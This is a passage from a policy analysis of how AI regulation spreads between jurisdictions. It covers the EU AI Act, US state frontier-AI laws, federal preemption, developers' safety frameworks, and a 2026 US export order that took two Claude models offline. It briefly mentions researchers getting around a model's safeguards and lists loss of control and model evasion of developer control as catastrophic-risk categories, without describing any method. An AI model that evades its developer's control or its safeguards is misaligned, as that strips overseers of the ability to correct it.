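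Canada abandoned its attempt at a risk-based AI law like Europe's. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed in 2022, lapsed when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025. Canada's 2026 strategy commits it to expanding its AI safety institute. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law, because the government prioritises commercialising the technology. Canada has a voluntary code for developers, but the expert said it carries little weight because major frontier developers have not signed it.

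Vietnam, which is outside the sample, passed an AI law in December 2025 that divides systems into high, medium and low risk. These tiers resemble the EU's classification by use, but they are not evidence that Vietnam also adopted the EU's duties for general-purpose models.

Several other governments have AI bills that have not passed. Chile's has been before its legislature since 2024. One Chilean expert described the government's revised text as closely modelled on the AI Act and said that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not pushed the bill forward. Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would place binding duties on model providers. If Kenya's bill passed, the customer in Nairobi would have a domestic regulator to complain to, but for now Kenya has a strategy and no binding AI law.

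Switzerland chose to adapt its existing laws to the Council of Europe's AI convention. An expert who reviewed the Swiss results attributed the lack of domestic rules partly to the fact that the EU's AI Act already covers Swiss companies that sell in the EU. A law that applies abroad can therefore make other governments less likely to copy it. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but this is poor evidence of voluntary imitation because membership of the European Economic Area commits Norway by treaty to adopt EU market rules.

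### Why the AI Act has few copies

CEPA's Bologa argues that few governments are copying the Act, for several reasons. The Act combines product-safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law that even European lawyers find hard to interpret. It requires companies to pay for assessments and documentation before they earn anything from a product. The EU also acted before international bodies had settled on an approach. Finally, nearly all governments agreed that people needed privacy, but many see AI mainly as an economic opportunity.

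Her account fits the Korean and Canadian cases well, but she gives Peru too much weight as a follower. She notes that Peru has two AI laws resembling the European blueprint, though analysts doubt that it can enforce them. Schwab and colleagues looked for Peruvian rules on general-purpose AI and found only prohibitions in a binding criminal statute. Peru did not require developers to assess risks, test models or report incidents.

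The Act's legal form may also limit what other countries can learn from it. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) explains that the EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power. It has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power to create a single market and used the method it already applied to toys and machinery. Providers must show that their systems meet technical requirements before selling them, usually by doing the checks themselves, and private standards bodies turn the law's broad terms into detailed specifications.

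Product-safety law treats risk as the likelihood of an accident multiplied by its severity. This works for an overheating battery, but Almada and Radu argue that it works badly for rights, because a loss of dignity is hard to quantify and many small harms can add up to a serious one. For example, a hiring system might slightly lower the chances of applicants from one district each time they apply. Each decision may look minor, but the effect on the district could be large after a hundred applications.

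Almada and Radu thought that companies were more likely than foreign parliaments to spread the Act's rules. Most countries, unlike the EU, can protect rights directly in an AI law. Governments short of technical expertise might still borrow the European text, including its weak protection of rights. Almada and Radu called this a side effect, in which exporting the law undermines the values the EU wanted to promote. They had a similar concern about the Council of Europe's convention, because a draft of the EU's negotiating mandate called for a treaty fully compatible with the Act.

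The later evidence supports the first half of Almada and Radu's argument better than the second. Parliaments have copied little. But where governments in the sample asked for risk assessments, they mostly named fundamental rights or general harm to society, using terms from data protection. South Korea left out the EU's heavy inspections before launch. The language of rights seems to have spread further than the product-safety procedures, which is close to the reverse of the side effect they described. This comparison is imperfect because Almada and Radu wrote about AI law as a whole, while Schwab and colleagues studied only rules connected to general-purpose AI.

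Supporters of the Act can reply that it is still young. Bologa herself thinks a widely reported AI disaster could send governments looking for a ready-made law such as the EU's. She also thinks a few large companies might find it cheaper to build to European specifications everywhere, which would pass the same requirements on to their suppliers. Those companies might then lobby for similar laws elsewhere, as Bradford expects.

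Researchers disagree about whether companies will apply the EU's rules worldwide, which would give them a reason to lobby for similar laws elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph (2026) that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers, at little extra cost. Such a company would have no reason to want Brazil, for example, to require the same documentation. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so customising them for each market would be expensive. If so, companies should have the strongest incentive to lobby for similar laws on severe-risk duties, but foreign governments have so far shown more interest in copying the rules for high-risk uses.

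The EU postponed those same rules in July 2026. A parliament that copies them now would adopt duties that no European company has yet had to meet, with no record of what they cost or whether they work. The political analyst Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues set out to examine, thinks the repeated delays and the political difficulty of acting against frontier developers have weakened the Act as a model. He also argues that governments could once export technology rules because few people paid attention, and that AI is now too prominent for that.

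The EU's delays cannot explain all of these decisions. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, before the Commission was seriously considering a pause, and South Korea had already chosen its lighter version. Vietnam still passed its law after the Commission proposed the postponement. The delays may have given Chile's new government another reason not to advance its bill, but the Chilean experts pointed to domestic opposition. At most, the EU's hesitation seems to have reinforced doubts that other governments already had.

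### How California's text reached New York and Illinois

American states have copied one another much more closely. California's governor signed SB 53, the first US state law aimed at frontier developers, on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers.

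SB 53 does not copy the AI Act. Its computing threshold is ten times higher, and a comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues found that "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", the law's concerns, have no direct counterparts in the European law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The states kept using the figure after the revocation.

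New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had finished its law. The bill would have barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after she and legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's. But following California's example also meant dropping the ban on release, which made the final law weaker in one important respect than the bill legislators had passed.

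Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled substantially on the California and New York statutes.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
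| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
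| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Separate limit for later violations |

The wording of Illinois's law shows direct copying from California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, enacted from SB 315, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing something specific, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon or evading its developer's control. California's law uses the same figures and almost the same sentence. An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), introduced as SB 3312 in February, proposed a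 public computing service called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute.

Illinois took its reporting deadline from New York's law instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed version of SB 315 printed before final passage, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register with the state.

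The annual audit is Illinois's own addition. Under the engrossed text, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own safety framework. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its framework, but the audit gives much less protection against a weak framework, because the law lets the company set its own risk thresholds.

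These duties spread easily partly because a developer that has met them in one state has little more to do in another. A framework posted on a public website can be read in Ohio as well as in California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. None of the three laws requires a regulator to approve a model before release, so legislators could adopt them without deciding how safe a model must be.

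Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as an effective national standard because developers operate their models across the country. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the result a patchwork. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since the core duties match but the deadlines and audits differ. A developer can comply with all three laws by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Doing this for a framework costs little, but a company with no users or operations in Illinois would have little reason to buy an Illinois audit. The largest developers serve customers there, so they are directly bound by the law rather than extending it voluntarily.

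Illinois politicians presented the copying as a substitute for federal action. At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes the law as part of a push for a national framework led by states.

### Utah and Colorado

Utah's HB 286, sponsored by a Republican, would have required large developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. It failed in 2026 after the White House told legislators that it opposed the bill. Utah has a Republican governor and legislature, which probably made them more responsive to a Republican president than their counterparts in New York or Illinois. Party differences may therefore stop states from copying each other's laws, even when the text is available and copying it takes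 little effort.

Colorado had tried something closer to the European approach. Its 2024 act covered high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions on jobs, loans and housing, and required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed the act under pressure from industry and the governor and then replaced it. The EU postponed its own rules for high-risk uses in the same period.

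Colorado's act would have imposed duties on employers, lenders and many others that use AI, including small firms with no compliance department. SB 53, by contrast, affects a handful of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which had already published safety frameworks. A law meets less resistance when another state considers it if it covers few companies and its duties resemble what they already do. Two laws are too few to prove this, but the same difference may help explain why the EU postponed one part of its Act and kept the timetable for the other.

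### How Congress could spread a state rule or end it

A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The Trump administration and its allies have sought this for AI since 2025. Their first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

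In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. In it he also criticised Colorado's act by name and asked officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the threats did not stop states whose leaders opposed the president. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that month, and Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 seven months later.

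Congress can preempt state laws in different ways, with opposite consequences for those laws. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. The table shows what would happen under each approach in New York and in a state with no reporting rule.

| What Congress passes | Deadline in a state without its own rule | Deadline in New York |
|---|---|---|
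| A 15-day deadline that states may tighten | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A 15-day deadline that states may not tighten | 15 days | 15 days |
| A 72-hour deadline that states may not tighten | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| A ban on state rules, with no federal deadline | None | None |

Congress could apply a state's AI rules nationwide in one vote by making them federal law, whereas it would take years for legislatures to copy them from one another. The federal law would also bind developers in states such as Utah, whose legislature did not pass a similar bill. But if Congress passed a weaker rule and barred states from exceeding it, the stricter state laws would no longer apply. If it imposed a moratorium on state AI laws without setting a federal standard, neither state nor federal rules would apply.

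A federal standard that states may not exceed also stops them from experimenting with stricter rules. Illinois added audits to a law that began in California. It could not have done so under such a standard, even one that included every duty in California's law.

Congress faced the same choice over car emissions. In 1967 it barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver. In 1977 it let other states adopt California's standards. The classic California effect therefore depended on federal permission, first for California to set stricter rules and then for other states to copy them.

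Preemption later won some support from both parties. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos's cyber capabilities had helped persuade her to support the bill.

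Readers of the draft disagreed about whether it would void the three state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that its preemption clause could displace all three. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override laws such as SB 315. The law firm's reading is more plausible because the state laws impose duties on companies for developing frontier models, the subject the draft reserved for the federal government. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, objected that the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

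On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a separate bill developed from that draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a national, risk-based framework for developing and releasing advanced AI. The bill's full title includes transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting, all of which states had already addressed. The states had therefore influenced the federal agenda before Congress decided what would happen to their laws.

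The November elections changed the bargaining by giving Democrats at least 259 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 Senate majority. Later that month, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to that report, as summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for developers that use AI systems to help build new models.

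Under that version, a shorter federal deadline might replace California's 15-day one, while Illinois could keep its audits if Congress required nothing stricter. The engrossed Illinois bill, SB 315, lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, provided that those rules are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. If the federal rules didn't meet those conditions, the developer would have to follow both federal and state rules unless Congress preempted the state law.

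The new Democratic majorities do not guarantee a federal floor. President Trump can veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach those numbers. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Republicans can therefore demand stronger preemption in return for their support, as Obernolte did with Trahan.

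State legislatures may move first. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships, according to Lau and colleagues. A legislature that wants a frontier law can now copy California's 15-day deadline, New York's 72-hour deadline or the Illinois audit. Each new state law makes a weak federal ceiling harder to pass, because more members of Congress would be voting to cancel their own state's law. Each one also gives developers a stronger reason to ask Congress for a single standard.

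## Whether developers keep one safety rulebook worldwide

California's SB 53 requires the largest American developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for one from its signatories. A developer could write one framework for every model it sells, or give each regulator a document that covers only the models sold in that regulator's market.

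A single worldwide framework could reflect a legal duty rather than a choice to apply the same rules everywhere. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the framework that SB 53 requires must apply to the developer's frontier models. If the same model serves customers in California and Nairobi, California law may therefore require a framework that covers both. The EU's rules offer a better test because they apply only to models on the European market. A developer that applied a purely European duty to a model it kept out of Europe would be going beyond what EU law requires.

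### Five developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the clearest example of one document written for two jurisdictions. It is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and kept its older Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own approach to severe risks and in places goes beyond what the law requires.

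Anthropic had made a similar arrangement in December 2025. It said its new Frontier Compliance Framework covers California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 remains voluntary. Anthropic was the first major developer to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

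Google has a single document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Its text names no statute, although a footnote links to Anthropic's post about California's SB 53. In December 2025, xAI (2025) declared that its framework complied with SB 53. The June 2026 version uses terms that a footnote credits to the EU code (xAI, 2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* updates an earlier document, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version more rigorous.

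| Developer | Safety documents | Laws named | Models covered | Duties limited by region | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance framework and separate voluntary policy | SB 53 and the EU AI Act | Those that meet California's or the EU's definition | Some follow-up duties apply only under EU rules | Signed |
| Anthropic | Compliance framework and separate voluntary policy | SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" | Its frontier models | None in its public summary | Signed |
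| Google | One framework | None in the text | Its frontier models | None | Signed |
| xAI | One framework | SB 53, with terms from the EU code in the 2026 version | xAI's models, such as Grok | None in its introduction | Safety chapter only |
| Meta | One framework | None in its introduction | Models with frontier capabilities | None in its introduction | Refused |

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one document covering what the law requires and another setting out voluntary commitments. Both documents apply in the US and Europe. Anthropic says its voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI says its voluntary policy needs to remain flexible and may define catastrophic risk differently.

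Legal liability may be another reason. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic noted that developers would face monetary penalties if they broke the commitments in their frameworks. A promise in a compliance document is therefore riskier for the company than the same promise in a voluntary policy. Lawyers may prefer to put only the required minimum in the compliance document and leave more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy.

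A member of the GovAI team makes a related criticism in the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). The post calls the separate compliance frameworks unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to write one. However, Google's single document doesn't show which parts respond to which law, so outsiders can't tell what Google would keep if a legislature repealed one of those laws.

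### What OpenAI promises only under European rules

OpenAI's framework limits two duties to Europe. The first concerns its model reports, which record how it assessed a model's risks and what it did about them. OpenAI promises to reassess a model and update the report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting those risks no longer hold, for example after a serious incident or after further training makes the model more capable. This promise covers only models subject to the EU AI Act. The second duty is to write a corrective plan if OpenAI finds, in its yearly review of the framework, that it has departed from the EU code. It makes no equivalent promise for SB 53.

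Responsibility for compliance also differs by region. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, is responsible for complying with the California law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks "for EU purposes".

These limits matter less than they might seem to, because the first depends on the model, not the user. Once OpenAI offers a model in Paris, the model is subject to the Act, and the promised reassessment concerns the same model that people use in Nairobi. If the reassessment leads OpenAI to retrain the model or add a safeguard to it, users in both cities may benefit. Users in Nairobi would not benefit if OpenAI instead applied a new filter only to European accounts, which the framework doesn't rule out.

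The limits would matter more for a model that OpenAI kept out of Europe. Suppose it trained one with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's computing threshold but below California's. If the company sold the model in Europe, the framework would cover it. If it sold the model only in the United States, neither law's threshold would bring it under the framework. The voluntary Preparedness Framework might still apply, since it doesn't depend on these thresholds. Such cases are probably rare, given how few releases GovAI found missing or late in the EU.

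### How a rival's weak safeguards could lower Google's

Google's framework has no regional limits, but its standards can vary with the behaviour of competitors. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider which other models are publicly available and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards. It applies similar reasoning to the security of model weights.

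This makes sense if the only question is how much harm one more model would add. But it means that weak safeguards, as well as strong ones, can spread through a global framework. A lightly regulated developer in one country could give Google grounds to accept a higher risk for customers everywhere. The framework acknowledges that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

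Some developers have not published such safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, found no public safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Their models are the most likely to trigger Google's clause, since some are free to download and have weak guardrails.

### Who signed the European code

The code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models on the EU market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

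OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Anthropic said the code advanced principles the company had long championed. Elon Musk's company xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the safety chapter, which covers severe risks, and Meta refused to sign any of the code, according to a Reuters report carried by Outlook Business (2025). xAI did not accept the transparency and copyright chapters, under which outsiders would have learned more about its training data.

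Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt a company from the law behind it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that the Act's safety requirements generally bind any developer with a model in the EU above the computing threshold. Meta and xAI must therefore find another way to show that they meet the requirements covered by the chapters they rejected. Signing is a poor measure of European influence, because companies have much the same duties whether or not they sign.

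Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code had no obvious effect on what it sold in Europe. It had begun excluding EU developers from some Llama licences in 2024, before the code existed. Meta also later did much of what the signatories do. In April 2026 it published its new framework and a safety report on its Muse Spark model, but California law would have required similar documents regardless of the EU's code.

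### Practice came before the law

Most of what these frameworks contain is older than the laws they are now used to comply with. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and a developer piloted the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Google released its first version that month. By December 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks.

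The EU's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 the following month. Anthropic said the California law would formalise practices it and many other developers already followed. Anthropic supported the bill, so it had an interest in presenting the requirements as modest, but the dates support its claim.

The early adopters of safety frameworks listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* include Microsoft, Amazon, NAVER in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. Neither Canada nor the Emirates had a law requiring such a framework. These companies were following a commitment negotiated at a summit and the example of other developers, so the spread of frameworks across borders is not in itself a Brussels effect or a California effect.

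Governments still had some influence on the early documents. They organised the Seoul summit, and a company that expected regulation had a reason to write its own rules first. Companies also influenced regulators. Model providers gave feedback on the EU code's safety chapter through several rounds of drafting. OpenAI says its approach draws on METR's proposal, industry practice and the new laws.

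METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample document for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU code and to a lesser extent on SB 53 and METR's own study of company policies. A developer that copied it would be adopting European text, some of which restates what developers had already been doing since 2023.

A law that only codifies existing practice can still affect developers. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop them from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. The law may also cover companies that would not have made such commitments voluntarily. Comparing the law's text with the best existing framework would not reveal either effect, because both can occur even if the law adds nothing to that framework.

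### What would count as an added effect

To show that a law changed what developers do worldwide, a researcher would need to find a duty that developers added to their frameworks after the law appeared. The duty should also be traceable to one law, and developers should be applying it where that law doesn't bind them. The evidence would be stronger if companies outside the law's reach had not made the same change.

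Few duties differ enough between jurisdictions to show whether developers apply one jurisdiction's rules worldwide. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the main state and international rules all call for developers to publish a safety protocol, assess dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The rules differ on matters such as deadlines for reporting incidents. But a deadline for reporting to Californian officials does little for a user in Kenya, even if the company applies it strictly.

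Harmful manipulation is a better candidate for EU influence on developers' safety frameworks. It means using AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for instance in an election. The EU's rules name it as a risk, while California's definition of catastrophic risk concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control. OpenAI and Google, which signed the EU's code of practice, now include manipulation in their frameworks. Meta refused to sign, and its framework covers only chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

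Anthropic's descriptions of its compliance framework fit this pattern too. Its December 2025 post listed cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage; and loss of control. Its July 2026 description of the same framework added harmful manipulation, which the thresholds in its voluntary policy don't include. This suggests that Anthropic added manipulation because a regulator wanted it, although the first post may have been a shorter summary.

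It is less clear how much protection users gained. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it, as it does for the other three risks. It says the problem may be easier to handle by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. Google also labels its manipulation threshold exploratory. That threshold dates from September 2025 or earlier, since the list of changes in the April 2026 version of Google's rulebook treats it as an existing one. The European rule seems to have led several global companies to consider manipulation without yet producing a firm standard.

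Security is a more concrete example. In April 2026, Google raised the protection it recommends for model weights when a model could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The additions include dedicated teams to watch for insider threats, background checks, and simulated attacks by well-resourced groups. Google and OpenAI both use the phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which is unusual enough to suggest a common source, probably the EU code that both companies signed. Such security benefits users in every country.

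Even here, the law may not be the only cause. The GovAI team member notes that people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk to AI companies, and Google might have acted for that reason alone. The comparison with Meta is also weak evidence of causation, because Meta, which refused the code, may have differed from the other companies all along.

One change, however, made Google's framework less informative. Version 2.0 named the internal councils that would review the company's response plans, according to the Future of Life Institute. Version 3.1 adds a section on governance, the kind of content that regulators ask for, but refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI post criticizes the section for not specifying who makes which decisions or who can block a release.

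### Whether one report can satisfy several regulators

Whether developers keep one rulebook or several may depend on paperwork that regulators have yet to design. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) imagines a compliance team deciding whether to write its first EU model report for Europe alone or in a form that officials elsewhere could also use. He thinks the EU should make the second option cheaper, and expects this to spread its rules further than headline prohibitions would.

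He proposes a standard summary of each safety evaluation. It would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they tried to draw out dangerous abilities, and what statistical tests they used. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the result without ordering another test. If the EU accepted reports in any format, each country might design its own template, and the same team could have to prepare five different reports.

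In the cost model, a common format would raise the value of the European report outside Europe and leave less reason to maintain others. Christoph admits that some governments wouldn't cooperate. A country that wants its own AI industry may prefer local evaluations, even expensive ones, because they train local experts. He also says qualified evaluators are scarce, which gives regulators a reason to share results. Shared reports would spread European documentation methods, but a foreign regulator could read the same report and allow a model that the EU would restrict.

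### Companies that mention the AI Act

Surveys of company documents cover far more firms than the few that train frontier models. In July 2026, the Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed what almost 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI. According to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, nearly half of those that cited the AI Act were headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. The article treats this as a sign that the Brussels effect has survived. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reported that these companies had no legal obligation to follow the Act.

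A company based outside the EU that cites the Act may still be legally required to follow it. The Act binds foreign companies that sell AI products in the EU, and can bind others if people there use their products' output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of the 3,000 companies cite the Act and 290 of those are based outside the EU. If 250 of the 290 sell AI products in the EU, at most 40 could be following the Act without having to. The other 250 would be evidence of the Act's extraterritorial scope.

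The share also doesn't measure how many companies cite the Act. It could be nearly half whether 60 companies mentioned the law or 2,000 did. A company that cites the Act might be reporting that it has changed its hiring software for applicants in every country, or warning investors that European rules could raise its costs. The Brussels Times article cautions that influence is not the same as impact, and that the real test is whether people can challenge harmful decisions.

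In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. Of these providers, only Mistral, a French company, referred to the AI Act.

This is weak evidence of failure, just as the larger survey is weak evidence of success. Privacy policies deal with personal data, which the GDPR covers, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in the last month of the data. The study also excluded the main privacy policies of Google and Meta because they cover the companies' whole businesses. Tao and colleagues found that providers sometimes replace the name of a law with a broader phrase, so a policy may follow a law it doesn't name. Similarly, a company may name a law in its annual report but not follow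 it.

The edits are more informative than the names of laws. Tao and colleagues compared successive versions sentence by sentence and found 3,463 changes, caused mainly by new products and regulatory action. Companies often responded to regulators after a delay. Providers also copied and adapted one another's clauses, so a clause that one developer added under pressure from a European regulator could reach another developer's customers even if the second developer had never calculated the cost of a separate version.

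OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe but uses one safety framework for both California and the EU. This difference fits the pattern in the GDPR studies, where companies could easily limit a right to the people entitled to it. But a test of whether a model can help build a weapon concerns every user of that model, so a second rulebook for another region would save OpenAI very little.

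## What happened when one government ordered an AI system stopped

A developer with a safety framework can keep selling its model as long as it follows the framework, but some governments have ordered a company to stop serving an AI system or to stop training one on certain data. These orders are natural experiments because each began on a known date and researchers can compare the company's conduct under the order with its conduct elsewhere. But there have been few such orders, and several ended within weeks, so they provide little evidence of how companies would respond to a lasting ban.

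Regulators in Italy, Ireland and Brazil mostly changed what a company did in one region or with that region's data. In June 2026, an American order aimed at foreign users made two models unavailable to everyone, including Americans.

### Two Claude models go offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both ran on the same underlying model.

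American officials were already uneasy about who could use the Mythos models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company named in press reports denied any link. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

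The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models.

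Anthropic did not do so by that deadline. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers US export controls. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the letter did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The licence requirement therefore covered, for example, a German engineer on a temporary visa in Chicago, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees.

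Commerce often uses private letters of this kind, known as "is-informed" letters, to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) reports that several accounts describe the letter as the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than chips or other hardware.

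### Why Anthropic did not separate users by nationality

Anthropic says it suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Online services routinely estimate where a connection comes from, and the companies that kept AI products out of Europe could rely on this. Location would not have been enough here, because someone connecting from Chicago could be American or German.

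Many people also use a model without having an account with its developer. A company can connect Fable 5 to its own software through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. If an American bank builds an assistant this way and its staff in Toronto use it, Anthropic receives the bank's requests but may not know who typed them. The National Law Review warned customers that export controls could apply to such indirect access, including access by foreign contractors and by automated systems that pass requests to the model.

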